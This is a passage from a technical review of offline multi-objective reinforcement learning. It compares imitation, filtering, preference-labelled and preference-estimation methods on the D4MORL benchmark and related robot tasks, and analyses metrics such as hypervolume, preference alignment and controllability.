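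On the amateur Swimmer data, the filtered network outperforms its demonstrators, scoring 3.02 to their 2.11. In *[Re] FairDICE*, a replication study on the same benchmark, Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) explain that the amateurs' errors scatter around the expert action, so a policy that learns the average action learns something close to the expert's. When they drew actions at random from the learned distribution instead of taking its mean, performance fell considerably. Averaging therefore corrects for the amateurs' errors, but it also merges conflicting demonstrations.

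### Reading the lost hypervolume

Sparsity is misleading in these experiments because lower is better and identical policies get a perfect score. Squared-error cloning had lower sparsity without the filter on all ten datasets. On the amateur HalfCheetah data, sparsity (in units of ten thousand) was 0.00 without the filter and 0.57 with it. The network trained without the filter behaved nearly the same way for all 101 users, rather than finding a dense set of good trade-offs.

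HalfCheetah's rewards also make it possible to judge how bad that shared behaviour was. Each step earns at most 5 points on each objective, so 500 steps earn at most 2,500 per objective, and no set of policies can cover more than 2,500² = 6.25 million. The expert behaviour policies cover 5.79 million, so speed and energy conflict fairly mildly here and a good compromise must exist.

We can calculate a lower bound on how well that compromise performs. Choosing between policies at random makes the front convex, so at worst the missing area is a triangle in the top corner, with two sides of about 960. The midpoint of its long side is (2,020, 2,020), which covers 4.1 million on its own. Giving every user the same well-chosen compromise would therefore have been considerably better than using the network trained on unfiltered expert data, which covered 2.85 million.

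Without the filter, hypervolume halves, but we estimate that the average user loses at most about a quarter of their utility. A single policy with returns x and y has hypervolume xy, and its average utility over all weightings is (x + y)/2, which is at least √(xy). If we treat the unfiltered network's nearly identical policies as one, its hypervolume of 2.85 million implies an average utility of at least about 1,690, compared with the 2,200 that Lin and colleagues report for the same learner with the filter. We can only estimate the loss because they give no expected utilities for the unfiltered networks.

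### More expressive regularisers

Lin and colleagues tried replacing squared error with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) and with a diffusion policy. A CVAE is a network that turns the state and a random input into an action, so it can produce several distinct actions in the same state. Both methods can in principle represent conflicting demonstrators without merging them. When Lin and colleagues trained separate policies for the two opposite users on all the data, both methods beat squared error, and diffusion did best.

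They also tested conservative Q-learning, which has no cloning term in the actor's loss. Instead, it adds a penalty to the critic's loss,

α · [ ω·Q(s, π(s)) − ω·Q(s, a) ],

where a is the recorded action. Minimising this lowers the estimated value of what the policy would do and raises the estimated value of what the demonstrator did. That happens whatever the demonstrator's preference was, so the method has a form of cloning inside the critic and doesn't escape the conflict.

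The next table gives each hypervolume as a percentage of the behaviour policies' hypervolume, averaged over the five robots. The amateur averages look high mainly because the Swimmer demonstrators are easy to beat.

| Method | Expert, unfiltered | Expert, filtered | Amateur, unfiltered | Amateur, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 70 | 95 | 59 | 107 |
| CVAE | 71 | 94 | 83 | 107 |
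| Diffusion | 82 | 92 | 110 | 110 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79 | 90 | 105 | 110 |

Diffusion handles unfiltered data best on average. Filtering barely improves it when the demonstrators are amateurs, but helps on all five robots when they are experts. On filtered expert data, squared error does as well as the expressive methods or slightly better, so an engineer who knows the demonstrators' preferences may not need a more complicated policy.

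Diffusion failed badly on the expert Hopper data, which the averages do not show. It scored 0.96 without the filter and 1.46 with it, while squared error scored 1.63 and 1.98. In the earlier test, this was one of the two datasets on which diffusion did best for opposite users. That test trained a separate policy for each user, while this one trained a single network for all of them, so diffusion's advantage may not hold when users share a network. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference.

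Filtering can also do harm. It improved conservative Q-learning on seven of the ten datasets, most of all on expert Walker2d, where hypervolume rose from 2.55 to 4.54. But it lowered hypervolume from 1.71 to 1.45 on expert Hopper and from 1.84 to 1.80 on amateur Hopper, with a negligible drop from 6.28 to 6.25 on amateur Ant. One possible reason is that the filter limits the critic's data as well as the actor's, so the critic loses information it could have used. Applying the filter only to the cloning term and letting the critic learn from all the data would test this. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from better imitation and how much from changes to the value estimates.

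Lin and colleagues also write in their appendix that filtering slightly improved diffusion on the amateur data. Their table shows the opposite for four of the five robots, all but Walker2d. They switched the filter off for diffusion on amateur data in their main experiments, so the sentence probably has the comparison backwards. The differences are tiny, and each score is an average of three runs. The amateur Walker2d score for diffusion is 4.97 in the main results but 4.73 in the filtering comparison, under what should be the same settings. Gaps of a few per cent therefore deserve little weight, but the halving of HalfCheetah's hypervolume is far too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

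### Choosing the regularisation weight by trial

Since the best κ may differ from one user to the next, Lin and colleagues let the network take it as an input. They treat closeness to the recorded actions as an additional objective with its own weight, b, and scale the user's weights down to make room for it. The actor then maximises

(1 − b) · ω·Q − b · η · L_bc,

where η is a constant that sets the scale of the cloning term. Dividing by 1 − b shows that this is the earlier loss with κ = ηb/(1 − b). Training draws b at random between 0.2 and 1, so one network learns everything from κ = η/4 to pure imitation.

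When a user arrives, the method picks a value of b by drawing one from a bell curve, running the robot for ten trajectories, and shifting the curve towards values that gave this user more utility. It does this three times, which takes 30 live trajectories for each target preference, or 3,030 for all 101, so the procedure is not purely offline. Thirty trials pose no problem in a simulator, but with a car or a patient they may be exactly what offline learning was meant to avoid.

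Using trials to adapt the weight helped little. With diffusion on the amateur data, it raised hypervolume from 1.82 to 1.88 on Hopper and from 4.88 to 4.97 on Walker2d, and changed nothing on HalfCheetah. Even picking the best of 20 weights for each user, which takes many more trials, reached only 1.91 on Hopper and 5.02 on Walker2d. No simple rule predicted the right weight. Users whose preferences were common among the demonstrators did best with strong cloning on some datasets and with weak cloning on others.

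These small gains also bear on the filtering results, because Lin and colleagues used the adapted weights there. The unfiltered squared-error networks performed badly even with κ tuned for every user in live trials. However, tuning could not make the cloning term very weak, because b never went below 0.2.

*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, omits the live trials. It trains the diffusion learner on recorded behaviour preferences instead of estimated ones, and adapts it to a new user from a few demonstrations.

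### Why value estimates do not settle the matter

On D4MORL, a learner that relies on the critic often does worse than the demonstrators, though it should at least match them if the critic can reweight every recording for any user. Zhu and colleagues gave conservative Q-learning the correct preference label for each recording, while Lin and colleagues ran their own version without labels. The scores below are for the expert data, in the same units as before.

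| Robot | Behaviour policies | Zhu and colleagues, labelled | Lin and colleagues, unfiltered | Lin and colleagues, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.32 | 5.76 | 6.12 | 6.19 |
| Swimmer | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 | 3.21 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.79 | 5.63 | 5.65 | 5.70 |
| Hopper | 2.09 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| Walker2d | 5.21 | 3.21 | 2.55 | 4.54 |

No version matches the behaviour policies on any robot. The gap is small on HalfCheetah and very large on Hopper, where the labelled version did far worse than the unlabelled one. Labels can't explain that result, so the implementation must matter a great deal. With three objectives, Zhu and colleagues' version reached 0.78, against 3.73 for the behaviour policies.

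A lack of good demonstrations doesn't explain the gap either. *MODULI* (2024) presents a diffusion planner that takes preference labels and comes within about 1 per cent of the behaviour policies, or beats them, on all five of these expert datasets. It also reports that conservative Q-learning and several other baselines tend to collapse in parts of the preference space. Most of its baseline scores are identical to those of Zhu and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm those results.

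Value learning does better on datasets whose demonstrators had a single fixed preference. Lin and colleagues took nine such datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and recomputed each step's reward separately for speed and energy. Most users then had no matching demonstrator, but the diffusion learner, with no filter, still achieved a larger hypervolume than the recorded returns on all nine. On one HalfCheetah set, the recorded returns had a hypervolume of 13.2 million, the diffusion learner reached 35.6 million, and the squared-error version reached 33.9 million.

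The constant η was between 0.01 and 0.5 in these experiments, compared with 50 for squared error on D4MORL. Reward scales differ between the datasets, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but cloning was probably much weaker here. A weak cloning term worked where the demonstrators shared one preference and failed on the mixed data for Ant and Hopper. The two settings differ in too many other ways to say that the mixture of preferences was the reason.

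### Later studies on the same benchmark

*FairDICE* (2025) is a method for finding a fair balance between objectives. It gives each recorded action an importance weight and imitates actions with high weights more strongly. While replicating it, Adema and colleagues found a programming error in the experiments on simulated robots. The code multiplied every action by the weights of all the records in the batch instead of by its own weight, so every action counted equally. The published results of those experiments therefore came from plain imitation of the pooled data, with no preference as input.

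Those results had looked competitive with networks that do take preferences. The two studies score different things, which may explain why Lin and colleagues' experiments showed damage. *FairDICE* uses the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which rewards a single balanced policy. A user who wants balance wants roughly what the average demonstrator did, so averaging does that user little harm. Adema and colleagues suggest that D4MORL's policies for middling preferences, such as (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), behave so similarly that the pooled recordings have roughly one peak. If they are right, the damage falls mostly on users with strong preferences, and a score for balanced behaviour will not reflect it.

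The replication also gives a reason for caution about the size of any effect on this benchmark. The original *FairDICE* code imitated the pooled data much better than the unlabelled imitation baseline of Zhu and colleagues. Adema and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two training techniques, a gradually falling learning rate and a particular way of setting the initial network weights. Such details could also change how much conflicting demonstrations degrade a network's performance. Once Adema and colleagues had corrected the error and tuned the method, it did about as well as plain imitation on most datasets and clearly better on expert HalfCheetah.

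The later studies, including those by Adema and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, did not independently replicate the filtering comparison. Yang and colleagues' results, from November 2026, are the most recent. Their network takes preference labels and came close to the behaviour policies' hypervolume on most expert datasets, even with 30 per cent of the data removed to leave gaps in the range of preferences. They trained it on all the remaining data, then continued training on the recordings that no other recording dominates, together with the next-best layer. The extra stage raised hypervolume on 11 of 12 expert datasets. This selection keeps conflicting demonstrations, so the network still depends on its labels to distinguish them.

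## Experiments in which each demonstration carries a preference label

Labeling each demonstration with the demonstrator's preference can remove the conflict between demonstrations without discarding any of them. At the junction, a network trained with squared error to imitate every driver learns the average of gentle and hard starts. If it also receives each driver's preference as an input, it can learn a gentle start for thrifty drivers and a hard one for hurried drivers. But the network must use the label, and the data must include preferences close to the user's.

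### Adding a preference and a return to imitation

Zhu and colleagues published a method called PEDA (Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents) alongside their benchmark. PEDA imitates labelled recordings and also takes the return the user wants as an input.

For each step of a recording, PEDA computes a "return-to-go" by summing the remaining rewards separately for each objective. Suppose a thrifty driver with weights ω = (0.2, 0.8) earns 2 points for time and 5 for fuel over the rest of the recording. PEDA multiplies each sum by its weight, which gives (0.4, 4.0). It then attaches ω to the weighted return-to-go, the state and the action, and trains a network to predict the recorded action with the smallest squared error. PEDA has no critic, so overestimated values cannot affect the policy.

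PEDA has two main versions. MODT(P) is a transformer that takes the last 20 steps as input. MORvS(P) is a simpler network that uses only the current step and the average return still to come.

When the policy is in use, someone has to choose which returns to request. Requesting the highest recorded return on every objective would give the network an input unlike anything in training, because no driver was both the fastest and the thriftiest. Zhu and colleagues therefore fit a straight line from preferences to returns and request the returns it predicts. They fit this line to expert data even for networks trained on amateur data, so their amateur results depend partly on expert data.

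### How much a label recovers

The table gives hypervolume on the expert data, in the same units as before, with tens of billions for the three-objective Hopper.

| Robot | Cloning, no label | Cloning with label | MORvS, no label | MORvS(P), with label | Behaviour policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 | 4.88 | 5.52 | 6.41 | 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.53 | 5.54 | 4.19 | 5.78 | 5.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.07 | 3.74 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.21 |
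| Hopper | 0.28 | 1.23 | 1.73 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 0.06 | 2.29 | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.73 |
| Swimmer | 1.68 | 3.21 | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.25 |

Adding the preference label to plain cloning closes 74 per cent of the hypervolume gap between the unlabelled clone and the behaviour policies on Ant, 94 per cent on HalfCheetah and 71 per cent on Walker2d. Part of that gap comes from the measure itself, because an unlabelled clone has only one behaviour and its hypervolume is therefore a single rectangle, however well it performs.

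On HalfCheetah, having only one policy explains at most 1.7 million of the 4.3 million gap, because a single good compromise would cover at least 4.1 million, as calculated earlier. The rest is due to bad behaviour. The unlabelled clone covered 1.53 million, not much more than the 1.25 million that a HalfCheetah would cover by standing still for all 500 steps. Under the benchmark's reward formulas, standing still would earn 500 points for speed and 2,500 for saving energy.

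The clone did even worse on Walker2d, where averaging several ways of walking may not produce a workable gait. It covered 0.07 million, whereas staying upright on the spot would also cover up to 1.25 million, so it probably fell over early.

The unlabelled clones may also have been poorly trained. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they did better with amateur demonstrators (2.34, 2.92 and 0.91) than with experts, which conflicting preferences don't explain. The replication of *FairDICE* found that pooled imitation could do much better than this baseline. The first column therefore probably exaggerates the damage.

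The MORvS columns show that a return can partly replace a label. On Walker2d, MORvS scored 5.10 without a label, almost the same as with one. A request for high speed and little energy saving already reveals what the user wants. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate returns with their weighted sum on HalfCheetah, the score without a label fell from 4.19 to 2.89, while the score with one stayed at 5.78.

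Labelled cloning still falls 23 per cent short of the behaviour policies on Ant, 28 per cent on Walker2d and 41 per cent on Hopper. MORvS(P) had the same labels and came within 4 per cent of the behaviour policies, or beat them, on all five two-objective robots, so missing preference information can't explain labelled cloning's shortfall. The two methods differ in the requested return and in how many past steps they take as input, and the comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

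### When a network ignores its label

When Zhu and colleagues entered the preference as a separate item, their transformer tended not to use it. They also tried processing the preference separately before joining it to the other inputs, with and without an extra layer afterwards. Joining the raw preference weights to the other inputs worked best in preliminary experiments, but they give no scores for these.

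The difficulty probably arises because recent history already identifies the demonstrator. If a driver accelerated hard out of the last three junctions, a network can predict another hard start without the label, so training does little to make it use the label. Once the policy is driving, however, the history consists of its own actions, and one hard start makes another more likely. MORvS(P), which takes no history as input, outscored the transformer on all six expert datasets. This fits the explanation, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

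Policies can also stop responding to preferences when agents learn from live trials instead of demonstrations. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) use the term "representational collapse" for policies that behave similarly under distinct preferences. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, three of the five earlier methods they tested had a sparsity of zero, which they interpret as a collapse to a single policy.

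They attribute part of the problem to the way training combines objectives. The "advantage" of an action is how much better it turned out than expected. If an action has an advantage of +3 for speed and −2 for energy, equal weights give a combined advantage of only 0.5, although the weighted sizes add up to 2.5. In their experiments, combining the objectives early removed 60 to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages. Their method, D³PO, limits the size of the policy change for each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also adds the penalty

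( KL(π(·|s, ω) ‖ π(·|s, ω′)) − α‖ω − ω′‖₁ )²,

where ω′ is a slightly altered copy of the preference ω and α sets the scale. The penalty is zero when the difference between the two action distributions is proportional to the difference between the two preferences.

D³PO nearly doubled the best earlier hypervolume on the humanoid, from 208,000 to 403,000. Without the penalty, D³PO collapsed to a single trade-off. It also collapsed when Ambadkar and colleagues kept the penalty but applied the weights early, so the penalty alone is not enough. The penalty also doesn't control the direction of the difference, so a network that gave thrifty users a fast car and hurried users a slow one could satisfy it perfectly.

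The D³PO experiments are only indirect evidence about labelled demonstrations, because in labelled imitation each recorded action comes with its own preference, so opposing advantages never cancel. This kind of penalty might still help a cloned policy that ignores its label, but the experiments don't test that.

### Preferences that nobody in the data had

A label also helps less if no demonstrator had a preference like the user's. *MODULI* tests this with two reduced versions of D4MORL. "Shattered" has gaps within the range of preferences, so a network has to interpolate. "Narrow" lacks both ends of the range, so a network has to extrapolate. In the examples that *MODULI* plots, labelled cloning earned very low returns on the missing preferences, and most of MORvS(P)'s results did not match them.

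*MODULI* uses a diffusion model to generate a sequence of future states from a preference and a desired return. A second network finds the action that leads from the current state to the next one. To set the desired return, the method rescales each recording's return by the lowest and highest returns among recordings with similar preferences. Requesting a score of 1 on every objective then means doing as well as the best of those demonstrators. When the range came from the whole dataset instead, the same request was often impossible to meet, and hypervolume on the expert Walker2d data fell from 5.20 to 2.70.

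Even with this rescaling, the planner tended to respond to an unfamiliar preference with the nearest behaviour in the data. *MODULI* adds "sliding guidance" to counter this. Let ε(x, ω) be the noise that the diffusion model predicts in a partly finished plan x for preference ω. An extra network, the slider, learns how the prediction changes with the preference:

slider(x, ω) ≈ [ ε(x, ω + Δ) − ε(x, ω − Δ) ] / 2Δ.

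For a new preference ω, the planner extrapolates linearly from the nearest recorded preference ω₀, using ε(x, ω₀) + (ω − ω₀)·slider. For example, if the robot's stride lengthens as the weight on speed rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the slider lengthens it further at 0.7. The method should work best where behaviour changes smoothly with preference, and less reliably where a robot has to switch from walking to running.

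On the Narrow expert data, *MODULI* had a higher hypervolume than MORvS(P) on all six robots, for example 5.76 against 5.46 on HalfCheetah. On the Shattered data, the two had nearly equal hypervolumes for several robots. In a separate test, removing the slider lowered hypervolume on most of the nine Narrow datasets.

*MODULI* also reports how far the returns for missing preferences are from the best returns that a separate network predicts for them. On the Shattered expert Hopper data, this deviation, in thousands, was 0.22 for *MODULI* and 1.10 for MORvS(P). On the Narrow version, *MODULI* had the larger deviation, 2.42 against 1.37, even though its hypervolume was higher. A higher hypervolume therefore did not guarantee better results for users whose preferences were missing.

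Yang and colleagues tested their network, FP2, on the same reduced datasets. They added a training stage, which they call mid-training, on the best non-dominated recordings. This stage uses only 264 recordings for the expert Ant and 3,765 for the expert Walker2d, out of about 35,000 each. FP2 also has a training term that pushes apart its predictions for neighbouring preferences to keep them distinguishable.

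FP2 had a higher hypervolume than *MODULI* on 11 of the 12 reduced expert datasets. Most of the differences are small, with a median gain of 0.98 per cent across all 36 comparisons, including the amateur and complete datasets. The choice of baseline run can make a larger difference than this. On the Narrow expert Ant data, FP2 scored 6.24 and Yang and colleagues' own run of *MODULI* scored 6.18, but the published *MODULI* score is 6.36. The gain on the three-objective Hopper is more convincing because FP2 scored 3.81, well above both the new run of *MODULI* (3.15) and the published score (3.37).

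FP2 receives each preference both as numbers and as a sentence generated from them by fixed rules, such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency". On the Shattered expert Ant data, removing the sentence lowered hypervolume from 6.35 to 6.33, while removing the numbers instead lowered it to 6.07. A rough verbal label therefore preserved most of the hypervolume, but this doesn't show that each user got the right policy.

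### Measuring the response to a preference

To check whether users get the right policies, Yang and colleagues define a preference alignment score. For a preference ω, let y* be a reference return on the Pareto front and y the return that the policy earns. The score is

PAS = ½ · (1 + cos(y* − ω, y − ω)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

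On the Shattered amateur Hopper data, *MODULI* and FP2 (before mid-training) both had a hypervolume of 2.01, but *MODULI*'s alignment score was 0.28 and FP2's was 0.92. Mid-training then raised FP2's hypervolume to 2.11 and lowered its alignment to 0.59. On the expert version, it raised hypervolume from 2.01 to 2.08 and lowered alignment from 0.92 to 0.56. Alignment rose or held steady on most other datasets, but an evaluation using only hypervolume would have missed the drops on Hopper.

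The alignment score also has a weakness, because it measures direction and ignores distance. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the preference is (0.8, 0.2) and the reference return is (0.9, 0.5). Subtracting the preference from the reference return gives (0.1, 0.3). A policy that returns (0.82, 0.26) differs from the preference by (0.02, 0.06), which points the same way, so it gets a perfect score even though its return is lower than the reference on both objectives.

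*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument. It defines "controllability" as the degree to which a change in the preference changes behaviour in the intended way. Hypervolume and the usual form of expected utility can't measure this, because neither changes when the thrifty and hurried users' policies are swapped.

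They tested the argument with agents that learned by playing Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, each with three objectives. One agent received the preference and two baseline agents did not, so a measure of controllability should always score the first agent highest. But one baseline had a higher hypervolume than that agent in the battle game (1.33 to 0.37) and in Snake (1.17 to 1.02), and a higher expected utility in both games. The agent that received the preference scored highest on both measures only in Tetris.

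De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring a rank correlation for each objective instead. For fuel, one would run the policy under many preferences, rank the runs by their weight on fuel and again by their fuel score, and correlate the two rankings. Spearman's coefficient for this correlation is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher score and −1 if it always brings a lower one. A network that swapped the thrifty and hurried users' policies would score −1. Kendall's coefficient is an alternative that compares the number of pairs of runs in the right order with the number in the wrong order.

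In Tetris, the coefficients for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the battle game, the agent responded to the weight on experience points (0.74) but hardly at all to the weight on destroying towers (0.06). In Snake, one objective had a coefficient of 0.96 and another −0.66. Raising the second objective's weight therefore tended to lower its return, which a single average over objectives would have hidden.

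Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the response. If a car's fuel score rises from 2.0 to 2.1 to 2.2 as the weight on fuel goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the coefficient is 1, but the thrifty customer has gained almost nothing.

With three or more objectives, even a perfect policy can get a low coefficient. Suppose the only available returns are (5, 10, 0) and (4, 0, 10). The first is best for a user with weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the second is best for a user with weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The second user puts more weight on the first objective but correctly receives less of it. This cannot happen with two objectives, because raising one weight lowers the other. All three games had three objectives, so a low or negative coefficient may partly reflect the game's trade-offs.

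Expected utility avoids both problems if it is calculated from the policy that the network actually gives each user. A tiny response to the preference then raises expected utility only slightly, and the measure works for any number of objectives. It does not show which objective responds wrongly, so the rank correlations are still useful for diagnosis.

### Preferences stated in words

People usually tell a household robot what they want in words rather than weights. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark for preferences stated in words. It has 312 tasks and 37 preferences about how to carry them out, such as picking up a mug by its handle or keeping away from a particular object. Software generated demonstrations that follow each stated preference, and people reviewed them. The benchmark scores task completion and preference satisfaction separately.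 The preference score can be 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and counts only if the robot completes the task.

Li and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without training on preferences, the best model, π0.5, completed 97.5 per cent of the tasks with a motion preference, but its satisfaction score was only 24.4 per cent. That averages a quarter of a point per completed task, which is the lowest mark above zero, so the robot probably moved much as it would have without the preference.

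Fine-tuning on labelled demonstrations helped a great deal. The satisfaction score across all kinds of preference was 82 per cent, but it fell to 28 per cent when the same tasks and preferences appeared in unfamiliar layouts.

One reason may be that if every demonstration in one kitchen follows the same preference, the image of the kitchen is enough to predict the right movement and the label adds nothing. With 2,250 demonstrations in total, performance improved when the data included demonstrations in the same scenes without any preference. Li and colleagues suggest that these matched demonstrations help the network separate the preference from the task and layout.

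The model also had trouble separating preferences. Li and colleagues trained it on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then asked for the second alone. The robot completed 37.5 per cent of the tasks but never satisfied the second preference.

They then tested conflicting preferences. The data contained demonstrations of each preference for the same task and layout. Under the conditions it had trained on, the robot completed 73 per cent of the tasks with a satisfaction score of 63 per cent. When one instruction contained both preferences, the robot did not consistently favour either, and these figures fell to 66 and 48 per cent, even though the benchmark counted whichever preference it satisfied better.

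A preference can also conflict with the task itself. The benchmark gives priority to the task, but the robot completed the task and violated the preference in only 33 per cent of trials. In 29 per cent it satisfied the preference but failed the task, and in 38 per cent it did neither. As few as 24 trials could produce these percentages, so the difference between 33 and 29 per cent means little. The many trials in which the robot did neither resemble the failure of the car that averaged two safe routes and hit the obstacle.

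Unlike a weight vector, two preferences written as sentences don't specify how much of one aim to give up for the other. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can notice a conflict between them, weigh them or ask the user which matters more.

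## Experiments in which preferences must be estimated

A driving log may record speed and fuel use, but it rarely records how much the driver cared about each. When it doesn't, an engineer has to estimate the demonstrators' preferences or find a method that doesn't need them.

### Reading a preference from a return

Lin and colleagues estimate a demonstration's behaviour preference by dividing its vector return R by the sum of its entries:

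ω̂ = R / (R₁ + R₂ + …).

A drive that returns (9, 2) gets the estimate (0.82, 0.18). The reasoning is that policies that put more weight on an objective usually achieve more of it. For each target preference, the filter keeps the recordings whose estimates lie within a chosen cosine distance of that preference.

At the strictest setting that distance is zero, and hardly any recording would exactly match a target drawn at random. In their code, Lin and colleagues therefore draw the recording first, rather than the target, and then draw a target preference that the filter allows for it. With a distance of zero, the only target allowed is the recording's own estimate, so the strictest filter amounts to relabelling every recording with its own outcome.

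This estimate depends on the units. Suppose the best available returns lie on the curve x²/4 + y² = 1, where x is the score for time and y the score for fuel. A demonstrator with weights (w₁, w₂) does best where x : y = 4w₁ : w₂. For equal weights, that point is about (1.79, 0.45), and dividing by the sum gives estimated weights of (0.8, 0.2). The estimate overstates the driver's preference for saving time only because the maximum time score is twice the maximum fuel score.

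The error also lowers users' utility. A customer with equal weights is matched with the recordings that have equal returns, about (0.89, 0.89), but these came from drivers with weights (0.2, 0.8). Copying those drivers gives the customer a utility of 0.89, which is 20 per cent less than the 1.12 that was possible.

Halving the time scores turns the curve into a quarter circle, on which the estimate is exact. But rescaling doesn't help with every shape. The curve u⁴ + v⁴ = 1 encloses 93 per cent of its square, about the share that the expert HalfCheetah policies cover. On that curve, the estimate for a demonstrator with weights (0.8, 0.2) is (0.61, 0.39), and most other estimates are also too close to equal weights. An optimal demonstrator's weight vector is perpendicular to the front at the demonstrator's return, so recovering the weights requires the slope of the front there as well as the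 return.

D4MORL is a poor test of the preference estimate. Zhu and colleagues matched policies to preferences by the ratio of their returns, so the estimate almost necessarily agrees with the benchmark's labels. The gains from filtering on D4MORL are therefore weak evidence that filtering would help on logs from demonstrators who pursued their own preferences.

### Costs and failed episodes

Many tasks penalize energy use, which makes some returns negative. For a return of (6, −2), dividing by the sum of absolute values gives (0.75, −0.25), which is not a valid preference. A common fix is to replace negative entries with zero before dividing. This gives (1, 0), but a demonstrator who used ten times as much energy, for a return of (6, −20), would get the same estimate.

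*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of this fix on four simulated robots with an energy or control cost. Between 86 and 100 per cent of the estimated preferences put all the weight on one objective or split it equally. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a smooth version of the fix, log(1 + eᴳ), which is always positive. This hardly helps on these robots, because it turns a return of −2 into 0.13 and a return of −20 into nearly zero.

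Rescaling each objective by its lowest and highest recorded values works better, but it makes each estimate depend on everyone else's data. Suppose time scores run from 0 to 10 and fuel scores from −20 to 0. A driver who scored (6, −20) has an estimated preference of (1, 0). If someone then adds a single drive with a fuel score of −200, the first driver's rescaled fuel score rises from 0 to 0.9 and the estimate becomes (0.4, 0.6). The estimate now puts more weight on fuel than on time, even though this driver had the lowest fuel score in the original data.

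Failed episodes cause a different error. The motionless HalfCheetah from the previous section, with returns of 500 for speed and 2,500 for saving energy, would get an estimated preference of (0.17, 0.83). It may have been still because the true preference favored saving energy, or because it was unable to run. A hopping robot that falls after a few steps also gets a preference estimated only from its returns before the fall.

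### Telling a preference from a mistake

Some recorded drives are inefficient whatever their drivers wanted. If one drive dominates another, every user with positive weights gets more utility from the first. The clumsy thrifty driver from the introduction got a return of (2, 6) when (3, 8) was possible, and would have been better off with (3, 8) under any positive weights.

Even this test can misjudge a drive. As Yang and colleagues note, a front computed from a dataset is relative to that dataset, so a drive may look efficient only because nobody recorded a better one. Traffic can also make a skilled drive look clumsy. A driver who was both slow and wasteful may have been pursuing an objective that has no score in the log, such as avoiding potholes for a passenger with a bad back.

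A non-dominated drive may not be enough to determine the driver's weights. If the only alternatives are (9, 2) and (3, 8), every driver who puts more than half the weight on time chooses the first, so the estimate of (0.82, 0.18) is only one of many that fit the choice. Some non-dominated returns, such as the earlier (2, 2) alongside (4, 1) and (1, 4), are not optimal under any linear preference. A driver with such a return either made a mistake or had a non-linear preference, but the formula still gives plausible-looking weights of (0.5, 0.5).

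The same difficulty arises in inverse optimisation, which infers a decision maker's problem from their decisions. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, observe that most earlier methods assume a single objective and attribute differences between decisions to noise or limited rationality. They warn that this corrupts the inference when people are trading off several objectives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) measures the error in a decision by its squared distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal decision, and takes the weights that produce that nearest decision as the estimated preference.

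At the junction, the Pareto-optimal actions run from −1 to +1, and an action a is best for someone with weight (a + 1)/2 on fuel. The method therefore treats an action of 1.3 as an error of 0.3 by a driver who cares only about fuel. But if the same driver errs in the other direction and acts at 0.4, the method detects no error and estimates a fuel weight of 0.7. It cannot distinguish a mistake along the front from a different preference. More recordings would average out random mistakes, but they would not reveal that a driver always misjudges the pedal in the same way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) discusses the general problem of separating preferences from mistakes.

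This confusion can be harmless for training. An action of 0.4 is right for a user with a fuel weight of 0.7, no matter who took it or why. The most useful label for a demonstration is the preference it would serve best, which may differ from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's actual preference matters when the demonstrator is also the user, because a policy trained for the misread preference would repeat the user's mistake.

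### When relabelled data cover too few preferences

Relabelling recordings with their outcomes can do harm even when each label is reasonable. *Preference Coverage Collapse* (September 2026) tested this on agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent is given a preference, acts on it and stores the experience for later training. Relabelling replaces the requested preference with the trade-off the agent achieved. The study tested four algorithms on each of nine simulated tasks, with 16 runs in most of the 36 settings.

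Relabelling hurt performance in 19 of the 36 settings and improved it in one, even after a correction for negative returns. The worst loss in expected utility was about four standard deviations.

The study attributes the harm to what it calls preference coverage collapse. If a hopping robot keeps achieving roughly the same trade-off, nearly all its relabelled experience carries roughly the same preference, and the critic learns little about other preferences. In the settings where relabelling did harm, an average of 69 per cent of preferences had less than 90 per cent of the utility they had without it.

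Noisy labels explain little of this loss. On one hopping task, basing each label on all the remaining rewards instead of a single step's reward recovered only 7 per cent of it. Leaving out episodes shorter than 200 steps recovered 61 per cent, so early failures matter, but some of the worst losses came on tasks where episodes never end early. The critic's prediction errors were smaller for relabelled preferences in 34 of the 36 settings, so a low training error does not show that the network works well for all its users.

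The repair blends the two preferences:

ω_used = 0.75·ω_requested + 0.25·ω_achieved.

With these fixed proportions, 16 of the 19 harmed settings recovered, and the share of poorly served preferences fell from 69 to 6 per cent. The other three had only small losses to begin with. The one setting that had benefited from relabelling improved further, while one previously unaffected setting got worse.

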